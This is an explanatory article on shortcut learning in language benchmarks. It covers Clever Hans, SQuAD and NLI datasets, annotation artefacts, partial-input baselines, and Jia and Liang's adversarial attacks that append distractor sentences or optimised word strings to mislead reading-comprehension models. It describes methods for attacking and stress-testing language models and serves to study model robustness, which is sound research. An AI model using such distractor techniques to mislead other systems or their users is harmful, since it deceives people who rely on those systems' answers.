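# Adversarial reading-comprehension traps and shortcut heuristics in language models

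## What were the tests, and why were they compared to Clever Hans?

Researchers use tasks such as reading comprehension and natural language inference (NLI) to measure how well a computer program handles language. In reading comprehension, the program answers questions about a passage. In NLI, it decides whether one sentence follows from another. By the end of 2018, the best programs had passed the human score on the leading reading comprehension dataset. On the leading NLI dataset, they had come close to the rate at which human annotators agreed with each other.

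Between 2017 and 2020, experiments cast doubt on what those scores meant. Many of the programs relied on surface cues, such as words that appeared in both the question and a sentence in the passage. When researchers changed the text so that the cue pointed to a wrong answer, the programs often gave that answer. People in the field compared this to a psychologist's 1904 discovery about a horse named Clever Hans.

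### Clever Hans

Hans belonged to Wilhelm von Osten, a retired mathematics teacher who exhibited him for free in a Berlin courtyard. The horse answered questions by tapping a forefoot. When someone asked for two fifths plus a half, he tapped nine times and then ten, for nine tenths. He seemed to read German, name musical notes and know the calendar, and he answered strangers even when von Osten was away. A commission looked for tricks in September 1904 and found none.

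The decisive tests came that autumn. In *Clever Hans* (1911), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes alternating trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present knew it. Hans correctly tapped the number shown on a card in 98 per cent of trials when the questioner knew it and 8 per cent when nobody did. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men knew the sum. Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. The horse was right 89 per cent of the time when he could see the questioner and 6 per cent when he could not.

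Pfungst worked out which visual cues Hans relied on. After asking a question, people unknowingly bent their heads very slightly forward, which started the horse tapping. When the count reached the right number, they unknowingly jerked their heads up slightly, which stopped him. Once Pfungst knew the signs, he could suppress them to make the horse fail, or give them on purpose to get any number he liked.

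Hans was reading signals from his questioners, not doing arithmetic. This was a remarkable skill, since a circus manager had watched for signals and missed them. More ordinary exhibitions would not have revealed what Hans was doing. Harder sums and new questioners made little difference as long as the questioner knew the answer, because the cue always came with the right answer. Pfungst got a different result because he separated the two.

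In 2019, the language-processing researcher Benjamin Heinzerling compared language models to Clever Hans in *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived*, an essay for the online magazine The Gradient. His main example was BERT, a model Google had introduced the year before. BERT had scored 77 per cent on a task of choosing which of two background assumptions makes an argument valid, where guessing would score 50. Two other researchers, Niven and Kao, were suspicious of such a high score. They found that single words such as "not" helped predict the correct answer. When they built a version of the dataset in which those words were no help, BERT did no better than guessing.

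The name has since spread well beyond language research. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a study of clinical speech recordings, uses "Clever Hans effect" for any model that scores well by using features that correlate with the right labels but are unrelated to the task. It cites some models that classified chest X-rays for Covid-19 as well as before when researchers covered up the lungs, a test similar to Pfungst's use of blinders.

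### The two tasks

The standard test of reading comprehension was the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built it by paying crowdworkers to read paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles, write up to five questions about each paragraph and highlight the answers, which produced 107,785 questions. For example, one paragraph describes precipitation as condensed water vapour that "falls under gravity". When asked "What causes precipitation to fall?", the system has to mark the word "gravity".

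A person finds the answer by seeing that "under" introduces a cause here. A program could take a shortcut by looking for the sentence that shares the most words with the question and picking a likely noun from it. The dataset's makers anticipated this to some extent, since they asked workers to use their own words and disabled copying from the paragraph.

Systems receive an F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. If P is the share of the predicted words that appear in the correct answer, and R is the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the prediction, then F1 = 2PR / (P + R), usually multiplied by 100. For example, the correct answer might be "movement of the monsoon trough" when the system selects "monsoon trough". The scoring ignores "the", so P is 2/2, R is 2/4, and F1 is about 67. If annotators gave several acceptable answers, the best match counts.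 The final score is the average over all questions.

Rajpurkar and colleagues got a human score of 86.8 by scoring one crowdworker's answer against the others'. Most of the mismatches involved optional words, as in the monsoon example, and few were real disagreements about the answer. A program could therefore beat the human score partly by learning where annotators usually begin and end an answer. Later papers put human performance at 91.2. A simple statistical model scored 51.0 in 2016, the best system scored 84.7 by mid-2017, and BERT scored 93.2 in 2018.

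In natural language inference (NLI), a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and chooses one of three labels: entailment (the premise makes the hypothesis true), contradiction (it makes it false) or neutral (it leaves the matter open). Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, collected 570,152 such pairs, known as SNLI. They showed crowdworkers the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and asked for three new captions, one for each label. For the premise used in the instructions, "Two dogs are running through a field," a worker could write "There are animals outdoors" for entailment, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" for neutral, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" for contradiction. The score is the percentage of labels a system gets right, and random guessing gets about a third.

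Photo captions cover a narrow range of English, so Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) built MNLI, described in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. It has 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten genres, including telephone calls, travel guides and fiction. They collected the hypotheses in much the same way as before. BERT scored 86.7 per cent on MNLI, and individual human annotators had matched the final label 88.7 per cent of the time.

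### Why an ordinary test set misses a shortcut

Dataset makers normally set some examples aside for testing. SQuAD's makers split their articles at random, using 80 per cent for training and the rest for development and testing. This reveals whether a program has merely memorised its training examples, but not whether it has learned a wrong rule that works equally well on the training and test examples.

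*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a toy example. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned their positions. At least three rules would have passed the first test, based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and nothing in the training pictures indicated that shape was the intended one.

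A bigger test of the same kind would not have helped. Suppose a wrong rule agrees with the right one on all but a share ε of the examples from some source. A model that follows the wrong rule will score 1 − ε on average on any test set from that source. If ε is 0.02, the model will average 98 per cent, and using ten times as many questions will only measure that score more precisely.

Geirhos and colleagues call such rules shortcuts, meaning that they do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder or different conditions. For a language dataset, a shortcut (or heuristic) is a rule that gives the right answer on most examples without doing the task the dataset was meant to test. Whether a rule is a shortcut depends on what people intended. Sorting those training pictures by position works, and it counts as a shortcut only because people wanted a program that recognises shapes.

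Training gives a model little reason to learn more than a rule that usually works. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) illustrates this with the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge." The correct label is entailment. A model could choose it by working out who paid whom, or by assuming that a premise entails any sentence made from its own words. If the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge," the second method still gives entailment, even though the hypothesis no longer follows.

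MNLI's training data covers only five of its ten genres, so that systems can also be tested on unfamiliar material. The best of the three baseline systems scored 72.3 per cent on the familiar genres and 72.1 per cent on the unfamiliar ones. These close scores may overstate how well the system generalised, because crowdworkers with nearly the same instructions wrote the hypotheses in every genre. Any habit of theirs that gave away the label would therefore appear in both the familiar and unfamiliar genres.

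McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT on the same MNLI data. All of them scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on MNLI's development set, which comes from the same source as the training data and works like a test set. The researchers then tested the copies on sentence pairs that swap subject and object. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent, and no one could have told from the MNLI scores which copies would do well on them.

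The swapped pairs belong to a challenge set, a test set built so that a suspected shortcut gives wrong answers. The idea predates BERT. According to the survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), researchers were using hand-built "test suites" in the 1990s, especially for machine translation, and returned to them after a gap of about two decades. Because designers choose the cases instead of sampling them from ordinary text, a low score is evidence about the rule a model follows, but it is little evidence of how often the model will go wrong on everyday text, where such cases may be rare.

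*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) created a challenge set by adding a misleading sentence to SQuAD paragraphs, and the average F1 of sixteen systems fell from 75 to 36. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built a second challenge set, called HANS, for natural language inference (NLI).

A good score on a challenge set is harder to interpret than a bad one, because each set rules out only the shortcuts its makers thought of. If the stars and moons come in random sizes, a network can no longer pass by counting pixels, but it can still pass by using position. Geirhos and colleagues propose that, by default, a model should not be credited with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain the result. They adapted this rule from one that the psychologist Lloyd Morgan set out for animal behaviour in 1903. It puts the burden of proof on whoever claims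 the ability, but showing that a model actually used a shortcut still requires experiments like Pfungst's. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in the NeurIPS conference talk *On the Science of “Alien Intelligences”*, suggested that AI researchers still neglect such methods and recommended borrowing them from people who study babies and animals.

### Three kinds of system

The programs in the 2017 experiments could start with ready-made numerical representations of single words, but they learned to answer questions only from SQuAD, including from any regularities the crowdworkers had left in it.

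Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) first trained BERT on a large amount of unlabelled text, a stage called pretraining. They then added one output layer and trained the model further on labelled examples of a particular task, which is called fine-tuning. Pretraining gives the model a good deal of general information about language, but it still learns what counts as a right answer from the fine-tuning dataset, such as SQuAD or MNLI, so it can still learn shortcuts in that dataset.

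Large language models made the second stage, fine-tuning, optional. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 and tested it by prompting alone. They gave the model an instruction, sometimes with worked examples (typically 10 to 100 in the fullest version), and it continued the text without any change to its internal settings. They wanted to avoid fine-tuning partly because of shortcuts. They argued that a large model can pick up very subtle patterns and that a narrow dataset is full of patterns that hold nowhere else, so a fine-tuned model's benchmark score may exaggerate its real ability.

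This is why the old results don't automatically carry over to prompted models. The finding that BERT wrongly predicts entailment from shared words is about BERT after training on MNLI. A prompted model may never have had that training, so it may lack the shortcut or have acquired it elsewhere. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that prompting without examples avoids spurious patterns only if they aren't common across the pretraining text. Word overlap could well be a common one, since sentences that share most of their words usually mean similar things.

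Pretraining on a large part of the web can also expose a model to the test itself, a problem known as contamination. The 2017 programs didn't have this problem because their builders knew exactly which questions were in the training data. Brown and colleagues looked for overlap between GPT-3's training text and its benchmarks. They judged the effect on most scores to be minimal, but found a few datasets where contamination might have inflated the results.

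A current model that gets the judge and actor sentences right in both orders may have learned to keep track of who did what to whom in general. It may also have seen those very sentences, or many others with the same pattern, in training, since HANS and its code have been public since 2019. Its score would be the same in either case. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026), which tested eight large language models on altered inputs, likewise concludes that a model's robustness to such changes cannot by itself prove either understanding or memorisation. To distinguish the two, researchers need to test models on new sentences that use known traps, and on kinds of traps that nobody had published when the model was trained.

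## How did one added sentence mislead reading-comprehension systems?

By early 2017, some researchers suspected that SQuAD was easier than it looked. In *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017) pointed out that a system could answer many seemingly complex questions just by picking a phrase of the right type, such as a person or a date, near the question's words in the passage.

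Jia and Liang wanted to know whether published systems had learned much more than this rule. The rule works as long as the paragraph contains only one good match, so they added a sentence that provided a second match.

One SQuAD paragraph mentions that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. The question is "What is the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII?" A neural network called BiDAF correctly answered "John Elway". Jia and Liang then added a sentence to the end of the paragraph: "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." BiDAF changed its answer to "Jeff Dean".

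The new sentence is about a different man and a different game, and 37 is a shirt number, not an age. But it satisfies the rule because it contains a person's name close to the words "quarterback" and "Bowl".

### Oversensitivity and overstability

Jia and Liang were partly inspired by image recognition. In an example they showed in their conference talk, a network labelled a photograph as a panda with 58 per cent confidence, then as a gibbon with 99 per cent confidence after researchers made a tiny change to the pixels. This is an example of oversensitivity, in which a change that doesn't affect the meaning alters the output.

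Such harmless changes are hard to make to text because replacing even one word often changes a sentence's meaning. "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" share most of their words but describe different events. Jia and Liang therefore looked for the opposite fault, overstability, in which a model fails to respond to a change in meaning.

Jia and Liang called the Super Bowl error overstability rather than oversensitivity, even though adding a harmless sentence changed the answer, because the model failed to distinguish that sentence from one that would answer the question. Another SQuAD question asks after what year the number of new Huguenot colonists declined. "The number of new Huguenot colonists declined after the year 1675" would answer it. Replacing "new Huguenot" with "old Acadian" makes the sentence about other people, so it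 no longer answers the question. When Jia and Liang added a sentence like this to the paragraph, BiDAF answered 1675 instead of the correct 1700, treating old Acadian colonists as if they were new Huguenot ones.

A single model can have both faults. In *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, Niu and Bansal (2018) tested chat systems with some edits that should change the reply and others that shouldn't. For example, a system that offers to bring coffee when a user says "I want some coffee" shouldn't offer it when the user says "I don't want some coffee".

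One of their systems was trained on technical-support chats about Ubuntu, a computer operating system. They scored its replies by how well the technical verbs, such as "install", matched those in a real person's reply to the original message. Every system scored low on this task, and this one scored 5.94 out of 100 on unedited messages. Automatic paraphrasing lowered its score to 4.25, even though the paraphrases were meant to keep the same meaning. Adding a negation should have lowered the score, because the old reply no longer fitted, but the score was 6.06, not significantly different from 5.94.

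### The rule that makes the test fair

Jia and Liang describe each example as a paragraph p, a question q and a correct answer a. A system f has this ordinary score on a test set D:

Acc(f) = (1/|D|) Σ v((p, q, a), f)

Here v is the F1 score of the system's answer, the sum runs over every example, and |D| is the number of examples. An adversary A is a procedure that takes an example, and in some cases also the system, and returns an altered example. The adversarial accuracy is the average score on the altered examples:

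Adv(f) = (1/|D|) Σ v(A(p, q, a, f), f)

This number would mean little if the adversary could change the right answer or make the question unanswerable. Jia and Liang therefore required that a person would still judge the stated answer correct, and that the altered example stay close to the original. Their attacks leave the question q and answer a unchanged and add text s to the end of the paragraph p. The main requirement is then that s be compatible with the example, meaning that it doesn't contradict the correct answer.

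For instance, a sentence stating that Jeff Dean was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII would be incompatible. The paragraph would then support two answers, and a system could reasonably choose Dean.

The choice to put the added sentence at the end was partly arbitrary, but the other positions have drawbacks. Readers expect the first sentence to introduce the topic, and a sentence inserted in the middle can change what a pronoun refers to. In the Super Bowl paragraph, the second sentence starts with "He", meaning Peyton Manning. If the added sentence came just before it, "He" would appear to mean Jeff Dean.

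### How AddSent writes a distractor

Their main attack, AddSent, builds its distractor out of the question. Jia and Liang demonstrate it with "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

The first step is to change the question's meaning. A program replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites from WordNet, a dictionary database. It replaces names and numbers with the nearest word in GloVe, which represents words as lists of numbers that are closer together for words with similar uses. "Domestic" becomes "foreign" and "ABC" becomes "NBC", giving "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?" This is supposed to guarantee compatibility, since a fact about NBC's foreign business doesn't contradict one about ABC's domestic business. If the program finds nothing to change, it leaves the example as it was.

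The second step is to choose a fake answer of the same type as the real one. Jia and Liang defined 26 types, mostly using standard software that labels names and parts of speech, and picked one fake answer for each by hand. The fake answer for people was "Jeff Dean". The software labelled the real answer to the ABC question as a proper noun but not as any particular kind of name, so its fake answer was "Central Park".

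Next, the program uses about 50 handwritten grammar rules to combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement. In this example, the result is "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."

These rules sometimes produce bad English. For example, they turned "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" into "Tadakatsu moved the city of Chicago to in 1881." In the last step, five crowdworkers independently correct the sentence, and three others reject any version that is ungrammatical or incompatible. AddSent tries all the remaining versions on the system and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. If none remain, the paragraph stays unchanged, so the reported averages can include some unaltered examples, which would make the attack look slightly weaker than it was.

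The filtering worked well. Jia and Liang checked 100 cases in which AddSent had made BiDAF fail and found only one distractor that a reader could take as answering the question. The program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", which hardly changed the meaning. Seven others had minor grammatical errors, as in "The Alaskan Archipelago are made up almost entirely of hamsters."

### Attacks with less and more access to the system

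AddSent requires the system's answers to as many as five versions of a paragraph. A simpler variant, AddOneSent, adds one of the approved sentences at random. It requires no access to the system, and every system gets the same sentence.

AddAny needs far more access to the system, but its text doesn't have to be grammatical. It starts with ten random words from a list of 1,000 common ones and goes through the positions in random order. At each position, it tries 20 random common words and every word in the question, and keeps whichever one most lowers the system's expected F1 score. Calculating that score requires the probability the system gives to each possible answer. The final answer alone would be a poor guide, because most single-word changes don't affect it.

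The search stops once the system's top answer has an F1 score of zero. If three passes through the positions aren't enough, AddAny starts four more random sequences and continues with all five for up to three more passes. With a ten-word question, each pass through one sequence takes about 300 queries, so an example that needs the extra passes can take thousands.

For the question about which city Tesla moved to, the search produced the text "what 30 city 1880 what move city city medical move". BiDAF correctly answered "Prague" before this text was added and "medical" afterward.

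AddCommon works the same way but tries only common words, rather than drawing on the question. On the same example it found "finally back would move york hotel through then immediately later", and BiDAF answered "york hotel". The words can still overlap with the question by chance, as "move" does here.

Jia and Liang ran every attack on 1,000 random examples from SQuAD's development set. They tested four systems: the single and ensemble versions of two networks, BiDAF and Match-LSTM. An ensemble combines the predictions of several trained copies of a network.

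| Attack | Added text | Access to the system | Average F1 of the four systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 75.7 |
| AddOneSent | A random approved sentence | None | 43.4 |
| AddSent | The most damaging approved sentence | Answers to up to five versions | 31.3 |
| AddCommon | Ten common words | Answer probabilities, over many queries | 46.1 |
| AddAny | Ten words, common or from the question | Answer probabilities, over many queries | 6.7 |

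Matching on keywords and answer types explains the AddSent result well, but AddCommon is harder to explain. One question was about the law for judging whether someone is too insane to sit in the Scottish Parliament. The added words were "english our programs industry religion size ran maybe leave poor", none of which resembles an answer. BiDAF switched from the correct law to another law mentioned in the original paragraph. Jia and Liang said in their talk that they could explain some of the errors, but that others were less intuitive.

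### All sixteen systems failed, but people mostly did not

Jia and Liang had developed their attacks on those four systems, so the attacks might have been unusually effective against them. To check, they also ran AddSent on twelve other published systems. The average score for all sixteen fell from 75.4 to 36.4, and none scored above 46.6.

A high score on the original examples was a poor guide to which systems would do best after the sentence was added. The ReasoNet ensemble had the highest original score, but it fell from 81.1 to 39.4. The single version of Mnemonic Reader started at 78.5 and fell only to 46.6. Jia and Liang suggested that one of Mnemonic Reader's layers, which relates distant parts of a paragraph to each other, helped it gather all the evidence for the correct answer, but they did not test this explanation. A simple statistical model also fell, from 50.4 to 23.2, so the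 weakness wasn't specific to neural networks.

Jia and Liang tested whether the distractors also misled people by giving the original and altered paragraphs to crowdworkers, who copied out their answers. Three people answered each version, and the majority answer counted. The human score was 92.6 on the original examples and 79.5 under AddSent.

Much of that drop comes from AddSent's scoring, which takes the worst of five results for each question. These systems give the same answer every time they receive the same paragraph, so their worst result identifies the most damaging sentence. People also make occasional slips unrelated to the added sentence, and taking the worst result picks out those slips too. Suppose a group of three gets 5 per cent of questions wrong by chance. If five such groups answer each question independently, at least one will be wrong about 23 per cent of the time (1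 − 0.95⁵), even if all five see identical paragraphs.

AddOneSent avoids this problem because each question gets only one altered version. Humans scored 89.2 on it, a drop of 3.4 points, while the sixteen systems averaged 46.6, a drop of nearly 29 points.

Jia and Liang did not test AddAny on humans, because a person could not answer the thousands of queries it requires. Its score of 6.7 therefore has no human baseline. They did check 100 of the word strings that made BiDAF fail, and none contradicted the correct answer.

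### When the distractor worked

For each of the four main systems, Jia and Liang looked at the questions it got exactly right before the AddSent attack and wrong afterwards. In 96.6 per cent of these failures, the system's new answer came from the added sentence. For people, the figure was 27.3 per cent, which is further evidence that many of the human errors were ordinary mistakes.

Some wrong answers were also unusually long. In 5 per cent of its failures, the single version of BiDAF selected more than 29 words, the length of the longest correct answer in the development set. BiDAF predicts the start and end of its answer separately, so the distractor could move the predicted end into the last sentence without changing the start.

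The distractor was less likely to mislead systems when the paragraph repeated the question's wording. When BiDAF's ensemble version still answered correctly, the question shared a run of four words with the original paragraph in 41.5 per cent of cases, compared with 21.0 per cent when the distractor made it answer wrongly. This fits a system that matches words, because a strong match in the original text is harder for a distractor to beat. It doesn't prove that the system was only matching words, since a close match in wording might make a question easier for any reader.

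That system was also misled less often by short questions. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7 per cent of its successes and 11.8 per cent of its failures. AddSent always changes at least one word of the question to make the distractor. A long question still shares most of its words with the distractor, but changing one important word in a short question may leave the two with little in common.

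An attack's success also depends on which question words the distractor changes. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) tested AddSent on a newer SQuAD system and estimated how much each question word contributed to the system's answer. Of 1,000 attacks on questions the system had originally answered correctly, 508 succeeded. When the distractor lacked a noun or adjective that had contributed heavily to the system's answer, 63 per cent of attacks failed, compared with 40 per cent in the remaining cases.

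In one example, the question was who had been Count of Melfi. "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Bracco" did not mislead the system, but "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Melfi" did. The added sentence had to contain "Melfi" to mislead the system, which did not reliably distinguish a count from a mayor. Still, 63 and 40 per cent are not very far apart, so the missing words explain only part of why some attacks failed.

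### Shared and individual weaknesses

Jia and Liang also tested whether distractors chosen to mislead one system would mislead another, and those from AddSent usually did. Sentences chosen against Match-LSTM's single version lowered the score of BiDAF's single version to 40.3, compared with 45.7 for randomly chosen sentences. The two systems evidently had trouble with many of the same sentences.

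AddAny's word strings transferred less well to other systems. Strings built against BiDAF's single version reduced its score to 4.8, but Match-LSTM's single version still scored 58.4 on them, compared with 71.4 on the original examples. Even BiDAF's ensemble version scored 46.4. AddAny seems to work mostly by fitting the string to one particular system. AddSent is therefore better evidence of a weakness these systems shared, even though AddAny produced lower scores on the systems it targeted.

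One likely source of that weakness is SQuAD itself. Jia (2020) points out in *Building Robust Natural Language Processing Systems* that every SQuAD question has an answer somewhere in its paragraph. A system therefore never has to decide whether the text answers the question, and only has to find the phrase that seems most related to it. If the paragraph has only a few plausible answers, this is much easier than checking what the text says about each one. AddSent makes the easier method unreliable by adding another plausible answer. Better scores on SQuAD did not solve the problem. An ensemble of BERT models still fell from 91.5 to 61.1 under AddSent.

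Jia argues that distractors are common in real applications, even though a Wikipedia paragraph about the Super Bowl would not normally end with a remark about Jeff Dean's shirt number. A search engine has to rank a page that answers a question above every page that doesn't, including those that use nearly all the same words. Most of the other pages are easy to reject, but a system that relies on matching words could easily put one of the misleading pages at the top.

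## How could models answer without reading the whole input?

Jia and Liang added text to find out what systems relied on, while other researchers removed it. Natural language inference (NLI) should require both a premise and a hypothesis, so a model that receives only one of them should do no better than chance. If it does better, the sentence it received must contain clues to the label.

Researchers call this a partial-input test. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) divides it into four steps: choose which part of the input to keep, delete the rest from every training and test example, train a model from scratch on what remains, and score it on the reduced test examples. "Chance" here usually means the score from always choosing the most common label.

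Pfungst used blinders to restrict the view of the same horse, but here the researchers train a different model that was never given the missing text. The result therefore shows how well clues in the remaining text predict the answers, but not whether a model given the full input uses those clues.

### Labels that the hypothesis gave away

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on hypotheses alone, using only their words and pairs of neighbouring words. It reached 67.0 per cent accuracy on SNLI, compared with 34.3 per cent for always choosing the most common label. On MNLI, it reached 53.9 per cent on genres included in the training data and 52.3 per cent on genres missing from it, compared with about 35 per cent for the same baseline. The clues therefore carried over almost completely to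 new genres.

Some of them were single words. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, measured how strongly a word w indicates a label l:

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

A word's association with a label can be measured as the share of hypotheses containing the word that have that label. In SNLI, the three labels are about equally common, so an uninformative word would score about a third for each. But all 52 of the counted hypotheses containing "Nobody" were contradictions, as were 88 per cent of those containing "sleeping". Of the hypotheses containing "tall", 93 per cent were neutral, and of those containing "instrument", 90 per cent were entailments.

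Gururangan and colleagues called such patterns annotation artefacts and traced them to the ways crowdworkers save effort. A worker can easily write an entailed sentence by making the caption vaguer, such as by changing "dog" to "animal" or "guitar" to "instrument". For a neutral sentence, the worker can add a plausible detail, such as a reason for what someone is doing. For a contradiction, the worker can negate something or say that the person is asleep, which rules out almost any activity in a photograph. Length was also a clue, since half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words or punctuation marks were neutral.

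Each of these sentences is acceptable on its own. The pattern appears only across many examples, so a person checking the sentences one at a time would not notice it.

The workers shared responsibility with the dataset makers who wrote their instructions. In SNLI's instructions, the example about two running dogs changed "dogs" to "animals" to produce an entailed sentence and added a purpose to produce a neutral one. Gururangan and colleagues found both devices throughout the dataset and thought the example had probably primed the workers. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) likewise argues that annotators' biases start with dataset makers' instructions.

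Replacing the crowd workers with language models made the problem worse. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave SNLI's instructions to GPT-4 and two other models, then trained BERT on the resulting hypotheses without the premises. BERT scored between 86 and 96 per cent on the machine-written sets, compared with 72 per cent on the human-written one. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in about 134,000 hypotheses. A large crowd has more varied habits than a single model, which can repeat the same contradiction thousands of times.

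Poliak and colleagues tested a model that saw only the hypothesis on ten NLI datasets, and on six it did better than always guessing the most common label. The gains were largest on SNLI and MNLI, where people had written the hypotheses on request, but datasets built in other ways had problems too. In one, software had replaced words with supposed paraphrases and produced sentences like "That is the way the system creations". The model seems to have learned to label ungrammatical sentences "not entailed".

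On another dataset, the hypothesis-only model scored 86.6 per cent, while the best published result from a system with the full input was 80.6. The dataset's hypotheses included "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", which anyone could judge without a premise. Poliak and colleagues treat this case differently from the others because knowing that people are sentient is part of understanding language. The dataset is still a poor test of whether a system can draw conclusions from a premise.

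### Reading comprehension without the question or the passage

In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) applied the same idea to reading comprehension. For a passage-only test, they assigned questions to passages at random. For a question-only test, they replaced the passage with gibberish that had the possible answers scattered through it. They then trained existing systems on the altered data.

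| Dataset and missing item | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, verbs | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |
| Children's Book Test, prepositions | 55.2 | 56.9 | 30.1 |
| Who-did-What, people's names | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| CNN news articles, names | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| SQuAD, a phrase from the passage (F1) | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

In the Children's Book Test, the passage is 20 sentences from a story, and the question is the next sentence with a word missing. When the missing word was a verb or preposition, the system tested did slightly better when given gibberish instead of the story. The rest of the sentence may be enough to show which preposition fits, so a good score on those questions is weak evidence that a system understood the story.

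In the Who-did-What dataset, a model must fill in a person's name that has been removed from a sentence, choosing from 3.5 candidates on average. A model given no usable question still picked the right person about half the time. Kaushik and Lipton suspected that it had memorised facts about particular people. The CNN dataset prevents this by replacing names with neutral markers, and models given only part of the input scored much lower on it.

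They also tested bAbI, a set of 20 tasks built from short artificial stories. A system given only the story scored above 50 per cent on 14 of them. On one task, a system given only the question scored 91 per cent, compared with 93 per cent for a system given both.

SQuAD did best on this test. Kaushik and Lipton described it as designed with unusual care, although Jia and Liang had already shown that a distractor easily misled systems trained on it.

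### BERT and the argument task

The result that led Heinzerling to write about Clever Hans also involved a partial-input test. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, studied a task that supplies a claim, a reason for it and two possible warrants. A warrant is an assumption, usually unstated, that connects a reason to a claim. In one example, the claim is "Google is not a harmful monopoly" and the reason is "People can choose not to use Google". The system must choose between these warrants:

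- Other search engines don't redirect to Google.
- All other search engines redirect to Google.

The first makes the reason support the claim, while the second makes it support the opposite claim, because people who chose another search engine would still end up at Google.

All but one of the systems in a 2018 competition scored 60 per cent or lower. People averaged 79.8 per cent without training and 90.9 with it. BERT, fine-tuned on only 1,210 examples, reached 77.0 in its best run. Its median score over 20 runs was 71.2, and in five of those runs it failed to learn the task at all. Despite the best score, Niven and Kao doubted that BERT had the necessary knowledge about search engines and monopolies, so they looked for clues in the warrants.

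They used two measures of a word's usefulness. Coverage is the share of examples in which the word appears in one warrant but not the other. Productivity is the share of those examples in which the warrant containing the word is correct. The strongest single word was "not", with a coverage of 64 per cent and a productivity of 61 per cent. Always picking the warrant with "not", and guessing when the word didn't distinguish the two, would score about 57 per cent:

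0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5 ≈ 0.57

The same strategy would score only about 52 per cent on the test examples alone, so BERT couldn't have reached 77 per cent using only "not". Niven and Kao found weaker cues in other common words, such as "is", "do" and "are", and in pairs such as "will not". BERT seemed to combine cues, and it relied less on "not" than simpler models did.

Niven and Kao then trained BERT on the warrants alone, and its best run scored 71.2. Adding the reason raised the best score to 75.0, and adding the claim instead raised it to 73.2. They added these gains of about four and two points to the 71 and got 77, BERT's score on the full input. They said cues could entirely explain that score.

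That sum is weak evidence because gains from separate experiments need not add up, and these gains come from the best runs. The median scores fell when the reason or the claim was added.

Next, in a much stronger experiment, they copied every example, negated the claim and made the other warrant correct. For example, when the claim became "Google is a harmful monopoly", the correct warrant became "all other search engines redirect to Google". The new dataset contained both versions, so each pair of warrants appeared twice with opposite answers. A model that chose warrants because they contained "not", or any other word, would be right once and wrong once on each pair.

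The same is true of any model that chooses the same warrant whether or not the claim is negated. If it gets a share a of the original examples right, it gets 1 − a of the copies right, and its average is

(a + (1 − a)) / 2 = 1/2

Niven and Kao trained BERT on the original examples and tested it on this mirrored set. Its best run fell to 53.3 per cent, and the median was 50.5. They concluded that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. When they added negated examples to the training data, BERT scored above chance, but they attributed this to new patterns linking claims with warrants.

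Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models*, tested models on the same task without fine-tuning. They compared the probabilities each model gave the argument with each warrant. The large version of BERT scored 47.7 per cent on the original set and 51.7 per cent on the mirrored one. BERT's advantage on the original set therefore came from fine-tuning, when it could also have learned the cues.

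Niven and Kao recommended the mirrored set for all future work. But *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 46 argument tasks for large language models, lists the original 2018 dataset as its source for this task. A model could therefore still get a high score on that version by using the old cues.

### What a high partial-input score leaves open

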